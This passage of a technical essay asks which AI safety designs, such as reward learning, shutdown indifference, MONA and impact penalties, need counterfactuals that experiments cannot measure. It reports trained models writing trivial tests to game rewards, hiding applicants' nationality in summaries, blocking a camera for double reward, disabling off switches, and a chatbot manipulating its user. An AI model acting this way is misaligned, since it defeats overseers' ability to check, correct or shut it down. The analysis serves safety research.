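| Mother says "banker" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Father says "banker" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Choice of parent changes the career of | nobody | half of children |

When the parents always agree, the learning process is "uninfluenceable", because the reward function depends only on facts that the child can't affect. When they answer independently, it is only "unriggable", meaning that the choice of parent does not change the expected reward function. In a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey guessed that the first property resembles having no effect on any individual and the second resembles having no effect on average. The example fits his guess. If each child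 can ask only one parent, the data are the same in both columns, so they can show that the process is unriggable but not that it is uninfluenceable.

An unriggable process can still be completely reversed. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the average effect is zero, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

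Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, and so the same optimal behaviour. For the parents who answer independently, let B and D be the banker's and doctor's reward functions. We can define the true reward function as 1.5B − 0.5D if both parents would say "banker", 1.5D − 0.5B if both would say "doctor", and 0.5B + 0.5D if they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother does not know what the father would say, and the average over the two possibilities is (1.5B − 0.5D + 0.5B + 0.5D)/2 = B. The child behaves as before, but under this description is only discovering a fixed fact. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent is influencing its reward function.

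### Asking the nearer parent

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the career example in a small gridworld, where the reward is 10 for becoming a banker or 1 for becoming a doctor, minus 0.1 for each move. Their counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so it treats whatever she would say as correct. A standard agent uses the answer of the first parent it asks, or an even mixture of the two reward functions if it asks neither.

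When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoided them and went straight to the money. It valued this at 4.9, but its reward under the correct function was −0.1. The counterfactual agent went directly to the doctor's square and earned 0.9. When the parents answered independently, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer. It valued this at 5.2, but its true average reward was 2.45. The counterfactual agent asked the mother and averaged 5.0.

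The true value of following the father's advice depends on how often the parents agree. If each parent says "banker" half the time and they agree with probability α, the value is

α × (9.7 + 0.7)/2 + (1 − α) × (−0.3) = 5.5α − 0.3

which ranges from −0.3 to 5.2. Asking the father is better than asking the mother if α is above about 0.96. Data from episodes with only one question cannot reveal α. But a researcher could ask both parents in the same family, provided that asking one does not change the other's reply, and so measure it. Nobody can do the same for the envelope, because its owner cannot write a message with the agent both on and off.

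### Indifference to a shutdown signal

An agent with a long-term goal may resist being shut down, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares several remedies using a model in which an agent decides once before a human gives an instruction and once after. The instruction, H, is 1 if the human says "continue" and 0 if the human says "shut down".

The oldest remedy, utility indifference, pays the agent compensation when it receives a shutdown instruction, so that it gains nothing by preventing one. Its first decision then maximises

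E[R_task | H = 1]

which amounts to assuming that the human will say "continue". Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt trace to Taylor's post, instead has the agent maximise

E[R_task | do(H = 1)] + E[R_shutdown | do(H = 0)]

where R_shutdown penalises a failure to shut down.

For example, suppose an agent can build helper programs that earn 10 if they have no off switch and 9 if they have one. Failing to shut down on request carries a penalty of 100. Under utility indifference, the agent compares 10 with 9 and leaves out the switch. Under causal indifference, it compares 10 − 100 with 9 and puts the switch in. Conditioning on H = 1 also allows the lottery trick described earlier, in which the agent arranges to be shut down whenever it is unlucky.

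Carey and Everitt call causal indifference a special case of a path-specific objective, with the path from the first decision to the instruction removed. This case is unusually easy because testers can set the instruction directly, as with Taylor's button. They could tell some copies of the agent to continue and others to shut down, then add the two groups' averages. But under causal indifference, the agent has no incentive to tell the human what they need to know to give the right instruction.

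### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt propose a stronger requirement that they call shutdown instructability. It has three parts. With S = 0 meaning that the agent has shut down, and U standing for the human's utility, they are:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the human always asks for a shutdown when E[U | what the human knows] is less than E[U(S=0) | what the human knows].
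- Caution: E[U(S=0)] ≥ 0, so that shutting the agent down is never harmful on average.

They prove that any agent meeting all three requirements gives the human non-negative expected utility. The caution requirement is meant to stop an agent from making itself so indispensable that turning it off would harm the human.

The term U(S=0) is a potential outcome, and the vigilance condition compares it with what happens under the agent's actual policy. But the comparison is between two averages over humans with the same information, and that information comes before the shutdown, so a trial could compare both averages by letting some agents continue and shutting others down. All three parts are therefore at the intervention level. They are still difficult to test, because no finite number of trials can show that a probability is exactly 1, and both vigilance and caution require a measure of the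 human's true utility. Carey and Everitt point out that a designer who had such a measure could simply build an agent to maximise it.

A related result does involve a counterfactual. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is at least as good for the human as shutting down, even after any change in the human's wishes and behaviour that "preserves vigilance". A change preserves vigilance if every human who is vigilant before it would also be vigilant after it, with the same noise, which compares two courses of events for the same person. However, if everybody is vigilant to begin with, the condition only requires that everybody is also vigilant after the change, which a trial could check.

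The result matters for agents that guess what people want. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot manipulates its user, does the opposite of what the user then says, and still shuts down whenever the user would truly want it to. If the user came to want only to be obeyed, the chatbot's expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. A chatbot that followed instructions without manipulating the user would avoid this problem.

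### MONA and the overseer's forecast

*MONA*, the training method introduced earlier for its proof about incentives, has the agent choose, in state s, the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward. The overseer may think many steps ahead, but has to give approval without seeing what the action leads to.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic judge rewarded tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but failed a better set of held-out tests. When trained using MONA with the same rewards, the model scored lower in training but did better on the held-out tests.

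The loan experiment also compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA. By construction, the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that hid nationality in its summaries and scored higher than was possible without using it. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the first model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. They call the score on the edited applications a "counterfactual reward", but it is an average over those applications, so it is an intervention-level quantity.

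In the third experiment, an agent in a gridworld was supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would end the episode. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole for twice the reward, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the MONA agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it did well at some horizon without blocking the camera.

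MONA doesn't require an estimate of the default course. The overseer needs only an intervention-level forecast of what each action would lead to. The paper describes approval as the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. That improvement may be measured against a default, but, as before, a default that is the same for every action does not affect which action is best.

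The problem can return if the forecast relies too much on real outcomes. The paper ranks six ways of producing approval by how safe they are. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves. For most purposes, the paper recommends the second safest, in which the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. At the other extreme, an overseer who plays out the whole episode and rewards the action for the result recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent trained with MONA also misses strategies that the overseer cannot recognise as good, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol.

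MONA also does not help when a harmful strategy takes only one step. In the running example, a single post changes a user's opinion and earns a click. A recommender trained with MONA and no approval term would still compare 0.45 with 0.38 and show the polarising post. To prevent this, the overseer would have to rate that post at least 0.07 lower than the inert one. To set the ratings so that each post earned only the clicks it would get if it did not change the user's opinion, the overseer would need the nested counterfactual from earlier sections. MONA avoids that quantity only if the overseer judges posts in some other way.

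### Settling the level of a disputed design

The table lists what each design needs, with h(π) for the history under policy π and θ(π) for the reward function learned under it.

| Design | What it requires | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle, including Holtman's | E[S(F(unread), o)] | intervention |
| Decoupled approval | average report about k when the agent does a, with a and k independent | intervention |
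| Present reward function | E[R(h(π); θ_now)] | intervention |
| Unriggable learning | the expected reward function is the same for every π | intervention |
| Uninfluenceable learning, as Carey reads it | θ(π) is the same for every π in each episode | counterfactual |
| Counterfactual reward function | E[R(h(π); θ(π₀))] | counterfactual |
| Utility indifference | average task reward under π when the human says "continue" | intervention |
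| Causal indifference | average task reward if told to continue, plus average shutdown reward if told to stop | intervention |
| Shutdown instructability | rate of shutdown on request, and average utilities with and without shutdown | intervention |
| MONA | average immediate reward plus approval for a in s | intervention |

People who disagree about how to classify a design can write down a population of episodes and apply the kind of swap that turned Model 1 into Model 2 in the first section. If the swap changes the score of any action, the design depends on a counterfactual that experiments can't determine. For the oracle, swapping the profits that companies would have earned after a published forecast doesn't change any answer's score, because the score uses only the profits after hidden forecasts.

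With the envelope, by contrast, the better policy depends on how the owner's messages with the agent on and off are paired, which cannot be observed. The same was true of the news app's layouts. Suppose the owner is equally likely to ask for roses or tulips, whether or not the agent is on. An agent that plants whatever the actual message requests scores 1 if the owner would always have written the same message with the agent off, and 0 if the owner would always have written the opposite. An agent that always plants roses averages 0.5 in both cases.

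Sometimes the disagreement is about wording. "The message that would have been written" could mean this owner's message, or a typical message from owners whose agents are off. The code that computes the reward shows which meaning the designer used. If it draws a message at random from a group of owners without agents, the design is at the intervention level, and both planting policies score 0.5. A designer who wants this owner's wishes can ask the owner for the message before switching the agent on. The agent then works from the first of Armstrong's three instructions, but ignores anything the owner would have learned in the following hour.

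## Whether impact measures need counterfactuals

An impact measure is a penalty for disturbing the world. Researchers on low-impact AI proposed such penalties because designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone. A robot that carries a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, even if nobody mentioned the vase. In the formulation of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

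task reward − β × d(s; s′)

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the robot walks round the vase but will still break eggs to make an omelette.

Whether an impact penalty needs a counterfactual depends on its baseline and its distance measure. The baseline may be the state of the world when the agent started, which a designer can record, or the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing, which nobody can observe. The distance measure may compare two particular states or two averages.

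### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began. Its drawback is that the agent is also penalized for changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi would be an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

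The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. (Armstrong and Levinstein's earlier work on low-impact AI defined inaction as never switching the agent on.) The diner eats the sushi in this baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, a behavior known as offsetting.

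*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is then penalized only once for each action. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the designer simulates doing nothing from both the baseline state and the state the action produced, and compares the outcomes.

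Doing nothing can be harmful, however. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, the stepwise baseline is a crash, because that is where doing nothing leads. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) warns that the agent might then judge taking its hands off the wheel to be the least disruptive action.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommends a baseline of inaction since the start because of a further problem with the stepwise baseline. In its example, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Under a baseline of inaction since the start,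 the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. The same incentive to match the baseline gave the agent a reason to put the other vase back on the belt.

### Two distances

Relative reachability, the distance that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how many options the agent has closed off. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

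where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The distance is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

For example, a room with two vases has four states, depending on which vases are broken. With γ = 1, all four are reachable while both vases are intact, two are reachable after one breaks, and one is reachable after both break. The penalty is therefore 1/2 for breaking one vase and 3/4 for breaking both. An older measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, would give a penalty of 1 in both cases.

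Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Q_i(s, a) be the expected total reward, according to the i-th function, if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues that reward as well as it can. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The designer divides the penalty by a scaling term, such as Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅), and subtracts λ times the result from the task reward. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any reward.

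Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary functions. In each of the first four, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding one side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back.

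| Agent | Failures |
|---|---|
| No penalty | crate, person, off switch |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | none |
| Attainable utility, starting state | off switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility, inaction since the start | vase |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | off switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction since the start | off switch, vase |

All of these agents except the one with no penalty planned ahead with a perfect model of their world. A version of attainable utility preservation that learned without a model failed only the off-switch test, because it compared its actions with just a single step of inaction. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, with the paper's discount factor of 0.996. If the switch would end the episode one step later, the penalty for disabling it is 1 under the one-step comparison and 250 under a comparison with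 being shut down.

Later work has kept the general form of the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and penalises only decreases in the Q-values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the penalty to language-model agents, replacing Q-values with scores from a group of overseers. But according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied unwanted changes by language-model agents during evaluation rather than training.

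### Averaging before or after the comparison

Attainable utility preservation needs only intervention-level quantities. Testers could put the agent in state s many times, have it take the action in half of the trials and do nothing in the other half, and then let it pursue the auxiliary reward. The penalty is the absolute difference between the average auxiliary rewards in the two halves. In the opinion example, with one auxiliary reward that is 1 if the user ends up extreme, the penalty for the polarising post is |0.3 − 0.1| = 0.2 in both Model 1 and Model 2.

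Relative reachability compares the state that occurred with the one that would have occurred. Suppose extreme users never become moderate again, but moderate users can still become extreme. A user whom the post turns extreme has lost one of two reachable states, which costs 1/2. A user whom the post keeps moderate has lost nothing. If a is again the share of users who would be extreme after either post, the average penalty is

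(0.3 − a)/2

which is 0.10 in Model 1 and 0.15 in Model 2. The recommender acts only once here, so the stepwise baseline and inaction since the start give the same result. Switching to the stepwise baseline therefore doesn't remove the counterfactual. Averaging the reachabilities before comparing them does. The average reachability of the moderate state is 0.9 after the inert post and 0.7 after the polarising one, so the penalty becomes (0.9 − 0.7)/2 = 0.10 in both models.

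| Penalty | What it compares | Level in a random environment |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the starting state | two states in the same episode | intervention |
| Distance from inaction since the start | the actual state and the state this episode would have reached without the agent | counterfactual |
| Relative reachability with stepwise inaction | the actual state and the state after doing nothing at the last step | counterfactual |
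| Attainable utility preservation | expected values of acting and not acting from the current state | intervention |

In a deterministic environment, each average covers only one outcome, so averaging before or after comparing gives the same result. Krakovna and colleagues avoided the problem this way in their 2018 experiments, where they obtained the baseline from a perfect simulator and assumed a deterministic environment when estimating reachability.

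A baseline can also serve as a standard of performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites Kosoy's proposal to compare an agent with one that always delegates to a human. That comparison uses expected performance, so researchers could make it by running a trial.

### Impact incentives

Carey defines an impact incentive in terms of individual outcomes. Let W be a variable, π′ a baseline policy, δ a distance and c a threshold. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

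E[δ(W_π(ε), W_π′(ε))] > c

Both values of W use the same noise ε, so the definition compares what happens to the same user under two policies.

The diagram test requires only that W and some utility both lie downstream of the decision. If the decision can't affect W, then W is the same under both policies. If it can't affect any utility, then every policy is optimal, including the baseline. The test doesn't require a path from W to the utility, as the test for a control incentive does, so it also covers side effects. The recommender in the earlier example, which was rewarded for predicted clicks, had no control incentive on opinions but still showed the polarising post. It can have an impact incentive on opinions.

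Such side effects arose in simulations by Farquhar and colleagues, where training a recommender on a path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift, because the simulated users came to prefer whatever they were shown.

In the running example, let δ be 1 if a user's opinions after the two posts differ and 0 otherwise. The average distance between the polarising post and the inert baseline is then the share of users whose opinion depends on the post. The bounds from the first section put this share between 0.2 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, there is an impact incentive in Model 2 but not in Model 1, and the designer cannot determine by experiment which model is right.

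The lower end of the range is the average δ when we pair outcomes from the two arms of a trial so that as few pairs as possible differ. This is the optimal-transport distance between the two distributions of opinion. The upper end is the average δ when as many pairs as possible differ. The same method gives the range for any variable and any distance.

### Comparing distributions

Carey proposes avoiding the problem by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

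KL(P ‖ P′) = Σ_w P(w) × log(P(w)/P′(w))

Here P is the distribution of W under the agent's policy and P′ is its distribution under the baseline. For the polarising post, the divergence is

0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.9) = 0.154

using natural logarithms. It is the same in both models, and an ordinary trial can measure it.

But the divergence is zero whenever changes cancel out across people. In the two-channel news app, reversing the list incurs no penalty even if every user switches channel and therefore changes opinions, because half of the users subscribe to Blue either way.

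KL divergence also does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If "slightly extreme" and "violently extreme" opinions are equally common under the baseline, moving a tenth of users from moderate to either kind gives the same penalty. The penalty is infinite if the agent produces any outcome that never occurs under the baseline. The optimal-transport distance avoids both problems by using δ. It is just as measurable and never exceeds the true average change in individuals but, like KL divergence, it does not detect changes that cancel out.

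*SafeLife* uses a transport distance called the "earth-mover distance". Its levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die, and some contain "spawners" that create new cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley sample 1,000 successive states after the agent has finished, and 1,000 from a run without the agent. For each sample, they calculate how often each location contains each type of cell. They then calculate how far cells would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Two runs without an agent should give a distance of zero, but sampling error makes it about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. This error shrinks as the sample grows.

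Designers can recover some of the cancelled changes by comparing distributions within groups. Suppose again that the contrarians in Model 2 live in the countryside, and that nobody else does. The polarising post reduces the rate of extreme opinions from 1 to 0 among them and raises it from 0 to 1/3 among everyone else. The average distance within groups is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4

which is the share of individuals whose opinions depend on the post. Attainable utility preservation makes a similar refinement automatically, because it compares values from the current state. If that state includes where the user lives, changes in town and country can't cancel.

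*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that developers often use a divergence penalty to keep a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning. The penalty compares the models' actions, not their consequences. It still gives some protection, because the divergence between the consequences of two policies can't exceed the divergence between their actions.

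That protection can be weak. Carey mentions quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted policy's actions. Suppose the trusted policy shows the polarising post 10% of the time, and the agent chooses from the best tenth by clicks. The agent will show the polarising post every time, so its choices diverge from the trusted policy's by log 10, or 2.30. The rate of extreme opinions rises from 0.12 to 0.30, a divergence of only 0.115. A limit of 2.30 on the divergence between the policies' choices would therefore allow this change in opinions.

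### Sampling the two worlds separately

A second copy of the environment, run with its own random events, can also provide a baseline state. The algorithm in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper does this by drawing the next states of the agent's world and a reference world separately. This makes the average distance between the two states measurable, but it can penalise an agent that changes nothing, because random events alone can make the states differ.

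Suppose an accident breaks a vase with probability 0.1, and the agent does exactly what the baseline policy does. With shared noise, the vase has the same fate in both worlds and the distance is 0. With separate draws, the two worlds differ with probability

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Unlike the sampling error in *SafeLife*, this false difference doesn't shrink with more data.

A penalty that was the same for every action wouldn't affect the agent's choices, but this one varies with what the agent does. Suppose an accident has a 10% chance of happening if the agent does nothing, and the agent is penalized when the actual world differs from an independently sampled world in which it does nothing. If the agent changes the probability of the accident to x, the two worlds differ with probability 0.1 + 0.8x. Preventing the accident altogether reduces the expected penalty from 0.18 to 0.10.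 This may be desirable if the accident would break a vase, but the agent can also reduce its penalty by taking sushi away from a diner who has a 10% chance of eating it.

Separate draws can also hide real changes. The inert post differs from a separate copy of itself for 18% of users, and the polarising post differs from that copy for 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. Choosing the polarising post therefore adds only 0.16 to the penalty, although it changes the opinions of at least 20% of users. If half the users were extreme by default, every post would have a penalty of 0.5, even one that made everybody extreme.

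Instead of this distance, the 2020 paper uses a reward for each possible future task that both the agent and a reference agent could complete. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes any incentive to interfere if the environment is deterministic. The incentive can return if the agent's world and the reference world have separate random draws. Suppose the diner eats the sushi with probability 0.5, and a future task requires the sushi. If the agent does nothing, both worlds still have the sushi with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the agent takes the dish off the belt, the probability rises to 0.5. If the worlds shared the same draw, the probability would be 0.5 either way.

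### How a penalty creates an incentive

Carey points out that adding an impact penalty gives the agent a control incentive on the variable the penalty is supposed to protect. The penalty depends on users' opinions and the agent's utility depends on the penalty, so adding it creates a path from the post through opinions to utility.

The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks receives 0.38 for the inert post and 0.45 for the polarising one, and has no control incentive on opinions. If we subtract 0.5 for each user whose opinion differs from what the inert post would have produced, the polarising post scores between 0.25 and 0.35, so the recommender switches to the inert post. But with the inert post showing, its utility would fall by between 0.1 and 0.2 if opinions were as the polarising post would have left them, so it now benefits from keeping opinions where they are.

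The agent that put the vase back on the belt acted on this kind of incentive. Similarly, a recommender whose post had changed someone's view could reduce later penalties by persuading them to return to their original view. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective avoids this because it gives the agent no reward for changing the person's view or for changing it back.

Carey therefore recommends path-specific objectives where the worry is deliberate manipulation and other changes, such as users discovering new interests, are acceptable. An impact measure is better where the designer knows how the variable should behave and wants the agent to defend it, for example by suppressing posts from political campaigners who are trying to radicalise users. How much the agent defends the variable depends on the baseline. If a friend changes a user's mind over dinner, that change also occurs in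 the inaction baseline, so the recommender would be penalised for reversing it, whereas with a starting-state baseline it would be penalised for leaving the change in place.

### Choosing between individuals and distributions

A designer can decide which kind of measure to use by imagining two posts that each leave half of users extreme, just as the inert post would. The first changes nobody's opinion, and the second reverses everybody's. A designer who would give up some clicks to avoid the second post needs an individual-level measure. If the designer cares only about the number of extremists, perhaps because of its effect on elections, a distribution-level measure is enough.

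In some environments, individual changes don't matter. The random patterns around a *SafeLife* spawner grow back after the agent disturbs them, though in a different arrangement. In a chaotic system, a single harmless step can eventually change the position of almost everything. An individual-level penalty could then be nearly as large for that step as for real damage, while a distribution-level penalty would stay close to zero.

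People are harder to treat as interchangeable. An agent with a distribution-level penalty can offset a change to one person by changing another. Suppose a recommender made ten users in every hundred extreme and calmed ten others who would otherwise have been extreme. Its penalty would be zero, although it had changed the opinions of 20% of its users. Counterfactual harm would count the ten users it made extreme but not the ten it calmed.

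A designer who chooses the individual-level measure knows its value only to within a range, but this doesn't always affect the decision. The polarising post earns 0.07 more clicks per user. If the penalty is λ for each user whose opinion changes in either direction, the inert post is better in every model when λ exceeds 0.07/0.2 = 0.35, and the polarising post is better in every model when λ is below 0.07/0.4 = 0.175. Between these values, the designer needs either an assumption about how outcomes pair up or records of user characteristics that predict which way each user's opinion moves.

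## Whether simulators or the agent's own model can supply the missing counterfactuals

A designer who can't learn from users how their outcomes pair up might instead get the answer from a simulator, a model of users estimated from the platform's records, or whatever model the agent has learned. Any fully specified model gives an answer to a counterfactual question, so the difficulty is finding a reason to think the answer is true of real users.

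### Replaying a simulated world

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests driving world models using simulator replays like those described earlier. These models are neural networks that generate the video a car's camera would record if the car followed a given path. Developers often describe such videos as counterfactual predictions.

Zhang and colleagues built 186 test cases in the driving simulator CARLA. In a typical case, another car pulls out of a side street, and the question is what the camera would have recorded if the test car had been accelerating. They ran each scene as it originally happened, then with the test car on its new path, both with and without the other car. A model's video scored 1 if it matched the new-path run with the other car and 0 if it matched the one without it. Two leading models averaged 0.38 and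 0.31, mostly because they left out or misplaced the other car.

The models had seen only the footage from before the paths diverged, so they were predicting what usually follows such a start when a car takes the new path, which is an intervention-level question. The counterfactual also depends on what happened next in the original episode. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67 when Zhang and colleagues copied the objects visible in the rest of the original footage into the new camera view and let the same models fill in the gaps.

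This repair works because the other car moves the same way whatever the test car does. CARLA's scripts guarantee that, and it is a reasonable assumption about real traffic over the one second each test covers, since drivers take about that long to react. A variable that the action cannot affect has the same value in the actual and counterfactual cases, so observing it once is enough. The recommender's post, however, does affect the relevant variable, the user's opinion. A simulator of users will still return an answer, but as in the news app example, that answer depends on how the programmer used the random numbers.

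### Replaying a language model

If the system is itself software, someone can look up the random numbers it used. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a separate piece of code called the sampler picks one. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) ask what a model would have written with the same random numbers if someone had edited the model first.

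They assume that the sampler follows the Gumbel-max model described earlier, with words as the options. If nobody saved the random numbers, their method draws a set that could have produced the text. At each position, it draws a score for the word that appeared and lower scores for all the other words, then subtracts each word's log-probability from its score. Running the edited model with these numbers gives one possible counterfactual text.

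One test used an edit meant to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome and change nothing else. On Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the Louvre, the counterfactual text differed from the original by 10–15%. On 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, the edited model moved it to Rome only 54.6% of the time, and other details often changed too. In one case, a museum that Bernard le Gendre established in Paris in 1308 became one that Pope Hadrian established in Rome in 1108. Fresh samples from the original and edited models would not show the edit's effect on a particular sentence, because any two samples differ by chance.

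Even when the probabilities are known exactly, what an edited model would have written depends on the sampler. Suppose a model is about to name a city, and an edit changes the probability of Paris from 60% to 20% and that of Rome from 20% to 60%, leaving London at 20%. The original model wrote "Paris". The table shows what the edited model would have written under four samplers. Two of them lay the probabilities end to end as intervals between 0 and 1, draw a single random number, and pick the city whose interval contains it.

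| Sampler | Paris | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 33% | 10% | 57% |
| Single number, order London, Paris, Rome | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| Single number, order Paris, London, Rome | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| New random numbers after the edit | 20% | 20% | 60% |

All four samplers name each city equally often before the edit, and equally often after it. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, with more than two options, Gumbel-max is the only sampler that works by adding independent noise from a single distribution to each log-probability. They justify that form by its long use in theories of human choice. But engineers studying a program they run can read the sampler's code instead of relying on a convention. If the program uses a different sampler, the Gumbel-max answer is wrong for it.

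Testers can settle some questions about how an agent responds to its inputs by rerunning its software. If a model that approves loans reads the applicant's nationality from a form, testers can change that field, rerun the model with the same random numbers, and see whether the decision changes for that applicant. A response is defined by this comparison, which requires no assumptions about people. Rerunning the software would not settle the school example, where race also affects which school an applicant attends, because no stored number determines which school the applicant would have attended if their race were different.

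A chatbot's operators face the same limit. They can find out what message an edited chatbot would have sent at a given point, but not how the user would have replied, so they can replay a conversation only up to the first message that differs. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the recovery method to student writing, using a language model as a stand-in for the process that produced the text. This can generate useful variations on an essay, but students don't choose words with a Gumbel-max sampler, so the recovered noise describes the language model rather than the student.

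### Estimating what users would have preferred

Platforms record what they show users and what the users choose. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al.), discussed earlier, estimates counterfactual preferences from such records.

Nobody observes preferences directly, so the method assumes a known rule that links them to choices:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the selection) × exp(β × x·u)

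Here x describes an item, u describes the user's preferences, x·u is how much the user values the item, and β is how consistently users pick what they value. Carroll and colleagues argue that without such a rule, it would be too hard to infer preferences and learn how they change at the same time. Even with the rule, different estimates of preferences can imply the same choices, so they restrict the mathematical form of the estimates.

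Carroll and colleagues use one neural network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices, and another to simulate how those preferences would develop under a different recommender. Their main comparison is with a recommender that selects items at random, which they use to approximate having no recommender.

Carroll and colleagues trained the networks on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The simulated users chose more predictably when their preferences moved towards certain regions, so a recommender trained for long-term engagement had an incentive to shift their preferences there. They compared this recommender with one whose training objective also included engagement as judged by the users' initial preferences and by the preferences they would have had if shown random items. The table gives the true scores, with the networks' estimates in brackets.

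| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user actually had | 7.49 (5.58) | 5.28 (5.42) |
| The user's initial preferences | −0.08 (1.28) | 6.21 (5.57) |
| Those the user would have had with random items | −1.09 (2.05) | 4.57 (3.88) |
| Total | 6.33 (8.91) | 16.05 (14.87) |

The estimates correctly favoured the penalised recommender, but they were not accurate enough to show that the ordinary one had a negative score on the counterfactual measure. They also reversed the order of two penalised recommenders whose scores were closer. The one trained on the estimated users had a lower true total than the one in the table (15.52 against 16.05) but a higher estimated total (15.15 against 14.87).

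All this concerns simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers could look up. For real users, a trial with random items could check whether the networks predict choices correctly across the population, but not how one user's preferences under two recommenders are related. The penalty depends on that relationship because it scores the items a user chose under one recommender by the preferences they would have had under another.

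The method assumes that pairing. It carries over what it has inferred about the user's initial preferences and simulates everything afterwards with new random events. In the running example, if the records did not distinguish users before they saw a post, this would give the same figure as Beckers's method, 27% of users turned extreme. Experiments allow anything from 20% to 30%. Carroll and colleagues' own experiments used a shortcut that predicts how random items affect the user base as a whole.

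### What a capable agent must have learned

An agent trained on millions of users may know more about them than its designers do. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have some such knowledge if it adapts well enough to changes in its environment. They describe an agent by the policy it would adopt after each possible change. If those policies are all optimal, then in almost every environment they determine the causal graph and the probabilities of the variables that affect the agent's utility. If the policies are nearly optimal, the agent must have learned an approximate version. The result does not depend on how the agent was built or trained.

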